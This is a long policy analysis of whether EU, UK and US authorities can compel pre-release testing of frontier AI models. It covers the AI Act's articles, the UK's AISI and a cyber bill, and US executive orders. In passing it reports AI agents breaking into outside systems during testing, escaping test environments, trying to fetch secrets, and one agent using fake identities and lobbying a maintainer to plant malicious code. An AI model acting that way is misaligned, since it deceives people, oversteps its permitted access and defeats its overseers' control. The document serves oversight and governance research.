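One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as taking effect at release but covering everything the developer did from the start of training. The Commission could then fine a company in March for failing to assess risks the previous autumn, but it couldn't have demanded access in the autumn. This reading seems to fit Article 3(63) best. It would mean that the Commission has no power to test a wholly new model before release day.

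The Commission could make a stronger case for testing a new version of an existing model before release. If the developer already sells an earlier version from the same pre-training run in the EU, the guidelines treat the unreleased version as part of a model already on the market, so the exclusion for models not yet on the market is harder to apply. The dispute therefore matters most for models from new pre-training runs, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

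The question became urgent after several models, including OpenAI's, broke into outside systems during testing in 2026. Four members of the European Parliament argued that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The criticism is notable because one of them, Brando Benifei, helped write the Act as Parliament's lead negotiator, although the four were also arguing for new rules on liability.

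The Commission rejects their view. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the news agency AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such condition. Regnier's wording is closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes a kind of risk that general-purpose models can pose, so it doesn't answer the objection that an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

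An emergency ban would face the same difficulty, because the Commission needs a prima facie infringement, and before release a developer can infringe only the duties that already apply to it. Failure to notify is the clearest example. The Commission could argue that a developer that trains a very large model in secret has broken Article 52 whether or not it releases the model in Europe, although the Commission's own *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". If a developer has notified the Commission but tested its model badly, the Commission would need the Court to accept that Article 55 applies during development.

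### Models used only inside the company

The Commission could also have authority over an unreleased model that its developer deploys internally, because some internal deployment may legally count as placing the model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

The argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", as well as those it sells. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. On Pistillo's reading, if a developer turns an unreleased model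 into a coding assistant for its engineers in Dublin, the model is then on the market, even though no customer has used it.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that any use of a model in the course of business counts as placing it on the market, but concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

But Recital 97 also provides that the obligations should not apply to a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission likewise counts internal use as placing on the market if the process is essential for a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might meet that test. It is harder to say whether a model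 that only helps researchers train its successor would.

A developer might also invoke the Act's exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to show how deception arises would be exempt, but a model used to improve the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits the analogy has limits, since some pure science, such as CERN's, is done on a very large scale.

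If Pistillo is right, the exclusion for unreleased models protects much less than it seems to. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and in a comparable case the Commission could test the model during those months. But the argument only works if there is a link to the EU, such as staff who use the system there or output that the company uses there. A US developer that kept a model and its output away from its European offices would have a good counterargument. The argument also depends heavily on a recital, which isn't binding by itself.

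### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission said the AI Office would continue its compliance dialogues after August and if anything intensify them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official who similarly promised "constructive dialogue". Before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

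The first formal requests followed within weeks, probably on 24 August. The other reported date, 29 August, is less likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, after Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had confirmed the news. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data. Leading developers received separate requests about safety, including how they protect their models and monitor their use.

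OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked about safety. The AI Office wrote to both after finding that the documents they had volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

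Although the incidents happened during testing, the requests don't prove that the Commission's powers reach unreleased models. Both companies already sell models in the EU and have to answer questions about them, and neither is known to have challenged the requests in court.

Published reports up to early December 2026 describe no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93, no emergency ban and no fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator of this kind. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large online platforms, but fined no one in its first year with them.

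The Commission's ability to carry out a demanding evaluation soon is less certain. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the same time that the AI Office was adding 38 people. By October the whole office, which has many other tasks, employed about 125, according to The New Indian Express. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

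The Commission also needs somewhere to run the tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these environments are ready, the Commission may hesitate to take copies of a frontier model's weights, because theft from the regulator would be as serious as theft from the developer. It could still test a model on the company's computers, which is one reason the power to switch off logs is useful.

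US export controls can also limit the Commission's access to a model. The Next Web reported in the summer that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to The New Indian Express, the EU took months to test the model, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could arise again. Part of the delay came before August, when the Commission gained the power to compel access. But a US company can't easily obey a European demand for a model if its own government forbids the export. The Commission could fine the company for refusing, though a court might well take the US order into account.

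### The worked case before the Commission

The company in the example plans to release its new model in 30 days. Suppose it notified the Commission on time and the AI Office now wants to test the model before its release. The table assumes two weeks for the company to answer questions, four days to consult the Board, a week to set up access, and 20 working days of testing. The Act does not set any of these periods.

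| Step | If the AI Office asks questions first | If it goes straight to testing |
|---|---|---|
| It sends an information request | Day 0 | Not needed |
| The company answers | Day 14 | Not needed |
| It has consulted the Board and demands access | Day 18 | Day 4 |
| The company provides access | Day 25 | Day 11 |
| Testing ends | Day 53 | Day 39 |

Even the faster route ends nine days after the planned release. An evaluation doesn't suspend a release, so the company can release the model on day 30 while the tests continue. It could also refuse access until the release, arguing that the Act doesn't yet apply to a model from a new pre-training run. It would risk a fine if the Court of Justice disagreed, perhaps years later. But a company that wants to sell its model in Europe for years has good reason to cooperate.

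The Commission would need an emergency ban to stop the release itself, and this company has given it few grounds for one. The company has notified the model and run its own tests, so the Commission would have to make a prima facie case that those tests fell short of Article 55 and that serious damage was likely. The case would be easier to make if the company had never notified the model.

The Commission's legal position improves on day 30 because the model is then on the market. The Commission can demand access and restrict or withdraw the model without having to argue about scope. An order would cover only the EU, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model. If the company sells access through its own servers, it can cut off European customers within hours. If it has published the weights, a recall would achieve little, because people who have already downloaded them can keep and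 share their copies.

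## Can the UK government require access to a model before release?

The UK government cannot require access to a model before release. Parliament has not passed a law that lets officials demand a frontier model, order tests on it or delay its release, and the European Commission's powers don't cover the UK because it is outside the EU. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release with their developers' agreement. Labour promised a law in 2024, but ministers never introduced one. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI incidents to a cyber security bill, but the clause doesn't cover releases.

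*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the main official account of what is missing. The cross-party committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### What AISI gets by agreement

The government founded AISI in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, the major developers give AISI models before deployment, and it assesses the models' abilities and risks, according to The Indian Express. Its findings also inform international safety standards, which are still at an early stage.

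Voluntary arrangements can give the government extensive access to a model. In its July 2026 cyber exercise, AISI used an unfiltered version of Mythos 5, which it might not have obtained under a narrowly worded statute. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in the most serious incident of the exercise, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by creating false online identities and lobbying one of the project's maintainers to approve it.

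AISI's results also reach the prime minister. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was reaching a "tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his remarks to AISI's research on how long a cyber task a model can complete by itself. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported that AISI wrote to Burnham the day before he spoke, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

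The committee warned that a company that cooperates only by choice can still keep a new model from AISI until launch, stay silent about an incident, or go ahead when AISI thinks a model is unsafe.

A developer can defeat the purpose of an access agreement without openly refusing access. It could send the model only two days before launch, or send a version trained to refuse dangerous questions, and AISI would have no legal grounds to complain.

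Companies also decide whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. But British officials could not have compelled OpenAI to tell AISI about an escape.

Disagreement about safety may be the hardest problem to solve by negotiation, because it can arise even when cooperation is excellent. Suppose AISI gets full access and finds that a model gives amateurs real help with a dangerous virus, but the company's own testers consider the risk acceptable. The company can still release the model. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, developers told the committee's MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet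 them.

Ministers can appeal to the companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did so in October, saying "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

### The models withheld in September 2026

In September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published the same month, AISI wrote that Anthropic said it had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the US.

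The letter is good evidence that AISI lacked access to one important model, but weaker evidence of why, since a company can limit early access for its own reasons. As The Indian Express noted, ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

The government had no legal remedy, so it negotiated. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TechRadar quotes the minister as saying that the government had worked with the White House to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. ITPro reported that AISI again had early access to major US models.

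The tests on Gemini 4 Argon don't by themselves show that the problem is over. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and the announcement did not name every model that AISI was testing. Narayan did not promise that the access would last, and said that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A statute requiring companies to give AISI their models might have helped somewhat in September. As far as the reports show, the White House made a request, not a legal order, so a company with that duty would have had a strong reason to decline, or at least to ask Washington for something more formal. Without such a duty, the company faced no legal consequences under British law for agreeing.

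A British statute would have been much less useful if the US government had instead issued an export control order, as it did in June. The EU has had the power to compel access since August, but an EU official admitted that US export controls could again delay its testing. A British law would also need to apply before the model went on sale in the UK. Otherwise, a developer could offer the model only to Americans at first and not have to give AISI access in the meantime.

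### The AI bill that ministers never introduced

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That could have meant any of the five kinds of authority, from a duty to test to a power to stop release. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes a more specific pledge, to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". This would have been a duty to report, and the pledge did not extend to officials running their own tests.

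Ministers planned a short bill that would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, but they never published a text. It therefore remained unclear which version of a model companies would have had to supply, how long before release they would have had to supply it, and whether anyone could have delayed the release of a model that did badly in testing.

Ministers postponed the bill in 2025. The Guardian reported that June that they now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, which tied model testing to a much more contested subject. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that AI and copyright had just dominated the final exchanges between the Commons and the Lords over a separate bill on the use of data.

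The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session, did not include an AI bill. In September the Guardian reported that work on drafting one had lapsed. By then the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the bill, no longer existed. Burnham had broken it up on becoming prime minister, giving AI to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

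A backbench bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go further than anything ministers planned. It would ban superintelligent AI, defined as a system capable of seriously damaging the UK's security, and let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Depending on what counts as a precursor, this could include stopping the release of a frontier model. But the government does not back the bill, and Mondaq expected it to make little progress after its second reading, due on 13 November.

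### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 regulations that protect essential services against cyberattacks. Those regulations cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers, according to a speech in Parliament reproduced by Westminster Brief. The bill would add data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

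The government at first resisted treating AI separately. When an MP proposed amendments on AI in February 2026, a minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic". The minister said the government was dealing with AI risks "primarily at the point of use" and through bodies such as AISI (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). The MP withdrew the amendments.

Ministers changed their approach after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill and look at how operators could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". On 19 October the government tabled an amendment with a new clause on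 AI.

#### What the clause lets the government do

Commentators have described the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that officials would have wide freedom to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, and could make developers test their own models or face sanctions. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power to collect information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

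Miller's reading is better supported. Smith wrote before Parliament had debated the clause, while Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, wrote after MPs had discussed it in November. The phrase Miller quotes makes an incident the condition for using the power. This also fits the government's stated purpose, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises as learning how AI cyber security incidents occur and stopping them from happening again.

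The Commons debate also suggests that the clause did not give the government a general power to test frontier models. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. If the clause had given the government that power, testing those models would have been an obvious example.

The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Smith lists what officials could do and Miller explains when they could do it. Officials investigating an incident might well want to inspect a developer's systems, or have the developer repeat a test to find out what went wrong. Regulations meant to stop an incident from recurring could conceivably also require tests. But in both cases the government would be responding to an incident, and could not demand access to a model simply because its developer was about to release it.

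In practice, the government could use the clause on an unreleased model only after the model had done some damage. If a developer discovered that its unreleased model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, the clause would give the government nothing to investigate, because there would have been no cyber incident. The clause might apply if a model escaped during testing and disabled a British hospital's booking system, even though the model had no customers yet.

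The condition also excludes many early warnings. Miller's company found one of its own AI agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, and its defences stopped the attempt. Because no incident followed, a company could choose whether to report such an event. Miller also points out that a business can't lose oversight it never had, so the clause may not cover an agent that nobody was supervising.

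#### Whom the bill reaches

The bill's main duties fall on operators of essential services, not on AI developers. Polo warned in October that even incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning those operators.

A developer could still come under the bill as a "critical supplier". The bill would let regulators designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services, and those suppliers would have to meet mandatory cyber security requirements. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could fall within this category, wherever the developer is.

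Designation seems plausible for a developer under contract to run part of a power company's control room, but less so for one that has published a model's weights and doesn't know who is using them. In either case, designation is meant to protect the service that depends on the supplier. A regulator responsible for maintaining the electricity supply would have a reason to ask whether attackers could hijack the model, but little reason to ask whether it could help someone make nerve gas.

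Developers may also come under the bill as owners of data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing load for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A foreign company is covered if it provides the service in the UK. The regulator, Ofcom, would supervise the site's security and resilience, including its power and cooling, but this would not give it a right to evaluate the models running there.

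#### What still has to happen

The government plans to follow the clause with a consultation with industry and secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject such regulations but not amend them. The regulations are likely to settle practical questions such as who must answer a request for information and how quickly.

Ministers can't use regulations to go beyond the powers in the Act. If the Act allows them to gather information about incidents, they would need another Act to create a licensing system for new models.

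The bill had not become law by early December 2026. ITPro still called it "upcoming" on 1 December, and published reports do not mention royal assent, the final step in becoming law. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the bill was introduced on 12 November 2025 and had its third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026, four months before the government tabled the AI clause in the Lords. MPs therefore could not examine the clause in committee, and first debated it when the bill returned to the Commons in late November.

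Some peers wanted more than the government offered. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the kill switch, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

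### What the Commons committee proposes

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, several of which match the kinds of authority that Parliament has not yet created. The table compares current law with the committee's proposals, as SCL summarises them.

| Authority | UK law in early December 2026 | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | None for frontier models | Developers would have to complete a safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system |
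| Duty to report | None before release | Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims, and report incidents and near misses |
| Duty to be audited | None for frontier models | A regulator could require independent verification, and evaluators would get "meaningful access" |
| Power to test | None; AISI tests by agreement | Statutory powers would secure access to models |
| Power to stop release | None written for frontier models | A regulator could delay or prohibit deployment |

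The committee wants these powers in an AI Safety and Security Bill. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. British developers with the same test results would face the same limit, whereas under the EU's code of practice each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

AISI would remain separate from the regulator because the committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on. Developers may talk more freely to researchers than to officials who can ban their products. The separation would help less if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator, because developers would soon become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

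A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing, because the committee wants the safeguards to apply during development. They would then cover the summer's escapes from test environments, which a law limited to public release would not have covered.

The committee treats irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights, as a separate gap. A power to stop the release of these models is most useful in the days before publication. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more of them, and that British businesses may adopt them widely because they are cheap.

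But most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China, which the committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British regulator could forbid a company to sell a model in the UK and fine its British subsidiary, but it could not realistically halt a training run in Texas. The power to pause training would matter mainly for work done in Britain, such as that of Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

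The proposals are also a long way from becoming law. A select committee can't bind the government, which normally has two months to reply to a report. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, which will probably begin in 2027. The cyber security bill had already spent more than a year in Parliament without becoming law. If an AI bill were introduced in the summer of 2027 and moved no faster, it could not take effect before the second half of 2028.

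### Would compulsion cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the government's case against compulsion in a BBC interview soon after the committee published its report. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, the interviewer asked whether the law could force developers to allow independent testing, as Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had suggested. So Reynolds was not replying directly to the committee, whose chair, Liam Byrne, is among the MPs calling for a new law.

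Reynolds argued that frontier development happens in the United States and, after a delay, in China, so no other country can control it by passing a law. If Britain tried and lost access to the models as a result, it would have a regulatory system with "no one to regulate", which Reynolds considers just as bad as having all the companies and no regulation. Reynolds would rather Britain work with partners, prepare for incidents, and develop its own AI companies.

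If giving AISI access to test a model before release became a legal condition of selling it in the UK, a developer that withdrew that access would have to delay the British release or leave the market. The main risk of compulsion is therefore that British people and businesses would get models late or not at all, and that AISI would lose its early access too.

How likely that is depends on what the law requires. A developer might well delay its British release if officials could hold every new model for a month of testing. It would have much less reason to delay if it only had to send AISI the results of tests it had already run. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice already prepare a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, so sending the UK government a copy would take them little extra work. Reynolds's argument is therefore strong against a British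 power to stop releases but fairly weak against a duty to report.

The government's approach carries some of the same risk. In September AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, even though Britain had no testing law. Reynolds could fairly reply that ministers recovered access within weeks because relations with Washington were good, and that a testing law might have damaged them. That may be right, but it means Britain's access depends on the goodwill of another government as well as that of the companies.

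The EU's experience only partly supports Reynolds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell models in the EU, although the Commission can now fine them and demand access. But the EU has more than six times the UK's population, so a company willing to accept a burden to keep EU customers might not accept it to keep British ones. Some developers already release models later in Britain than in the United States.

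The UK could require more from developers without claiming authority over what they do abroad. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This condition would apply to a company's British business, over which UK courts have jurisdiction, wherever the company trains its models.

Prime Minister Burnham accepts part of the committee's aim. He wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing their risks, but hopes to secure this through the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement planned for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement that included the United States would answer Reynolds's objection, because developers could not avoid its terms by leaving Britain. The committee also supports international rules, but says ministers must not delay domestic safeguards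 while they negotiate.

### The worked case in the UK

The company in the example, which plans to release its model worldwide in 30 days, does not have to file anything in the UK. The EU's AI Office may already have the company's safety framework, but British officials have no right to a copy.

Suppose AISI hears about the model today and asks for a helpful-only version and 20 working days to test it. AISI would need that version by about day 2 to finish testing before release. The company could lawfully agree, offer the ordinary version for a week, or decline.

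If the company agrees, AISI might find in the second week that the model can break into hospital networks. It can tell the company, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can warn the hospitals. Burnham can also call the company's chief executive, as the prime minister did with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November. None of them can order the company to wait, so it can still release the model on day 30.

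The White House might also ask the company to withhold the model from British testers. The company could comply without breaking British law, and ministers would have to negotiate as they did in the autumn. If the talks again took several weeks, the model might go on sale before they ended.

The cyber security bill would not change this outcome even if it were in force, because the model has not caused an incident. Under the committee's proposals, a regulator could require independent verification and prohibit deployment in the UK until the company fixed the problem. The company could still release the model in the United States on day 30, and if it published the weights there, people in Britain could download them the same day.

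## Can the US federal government require testing?

No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models before release or gives an agency a general power to test them. The Commerce Department tests models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a second voluntary scheme, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials can also try to use older laws, such as those on export controls. Ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, though lawyers dispute whether the controls were legal.

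### What CAISI gets by agreement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST said at the time that the tests would build on voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House.

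Those agreements gave the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and some frontier developers had not signed one.

When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, the Commerce Department again told it to make "voluntary agreements" with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the two older agreements had by then been renegotiated to fit the administration's AI policy.

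Developers often supply CAISI with versions of a model that have reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Experts from elsewhere in government can take part through a task force, which NIST says had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release, because the agreements also cover models already on sale. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations came before release.

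No law requires a developer to sign an agreement with CAISI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026), an entry in a database of regulation, therefore uses a misleading label when it lists the May agreements under "Testing requirement".

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn, after Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its agreements as voluntary, but it is unclear how much testing the centre can now do. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*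 reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, had no permanent director and received $10 million a year. It may still be testing models without publishing the results.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos preview showed that a model could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

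The benchmark is a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The definition has no threshold for training compute and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A model that could help an amateur grow a virus would therefore not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agreements are broader in this respect because its remit includes both kinds of weapon.

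Under the framework, developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that gave its partners the model a month before the public launch might have to show it to the government two months before the launch. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying that 30 days meant calendar days, that an earlier draft had allowed 90, and that the scheme was only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability. The order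 doesn't contain that last limit, so whether it holds in practice depends on where the NSA sets the threshold.

#### Why the order does not make testing mandatory

The order calls the framework "voluntary", describes what developers may do under it, and sets no penalty for not participating. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

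Federal News Network calls the framework voluntary, but also writes that developers "will provide" access 30 days before they release a model to anyone else. Readers who saw only that sentence could reasonably mistake this for a duty. Earlier reports may have added to the confusion, because an unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Campaigners who wanted compulsory review knew the order didn't require it. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make the protections mandatory.

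Section 3(c) of the order only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Just Security argued that section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. That is right about the order but not about the government's powers as a whole.

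### How voluntary the scheme is in practice

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models on 12 June, even though Anthropic had previewed them to the government before releasing them and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) therefore asks how voluntary the review really is. Two weeks after the restriction, another developer previewed its next models to the government. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this arrangement a "short-term step".

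That second company limited its release without any published legal order, two weeks after the government showed what it could do to a competitor. It may have agreed with officials about the risk or wanted to avoid the same treatment.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form", and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, stresses that the order encourages early access but doesn't require it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before the government finishes, or if the two sides disagree about a fix. The developer can apparently release the model, but it knows the government could retaliate through the law or its spending.

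Informal pressure may get officials the access they want, but it has no published criteria and leaves a company with no decision to appeal. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Informal pressure could also be too weak, because a developer with good political connections could skip the tests and officials might not respond.

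### What has happened since

An official said in August that the administration had completed the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. Outsiders could not tell which version of a model a developer should supply, or what the government would do with bad results.

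Later that month the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as voluntary and "morally binding". The signatories promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, commission independent assessments, and set up board committees to receive the auditors' reports. The accord gives the government no right to test a model and creates no legal duty to be audited, though Congress could create that duty by putting these promises into a statute.

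On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations, including on how companies report breaches, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. The force can recommend compulsory testing, but the president can't give it a power that no statute grants.

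### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government has imposed a general duty on frontier developers once, through President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

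Section 4.2 of that order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies that were developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and how they protected the work against theft;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
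- the results of adversarial ("red-team") tests, and any steps taken in response.

Section 4.2 required companies to give the government their test results, but it did not let officials run their own tests or delay a release. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the section as imposing "testing and reporting requirements", though "reporting" is more accurate than "testing".

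In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required companies to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau adopted the rule, and no general federal reporting duty has replaced it.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel testing?

Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) explains that this power lets officials take testimony and inspect a company's "books, records and properties". Officials usually use it to find weak points in military supply chains.

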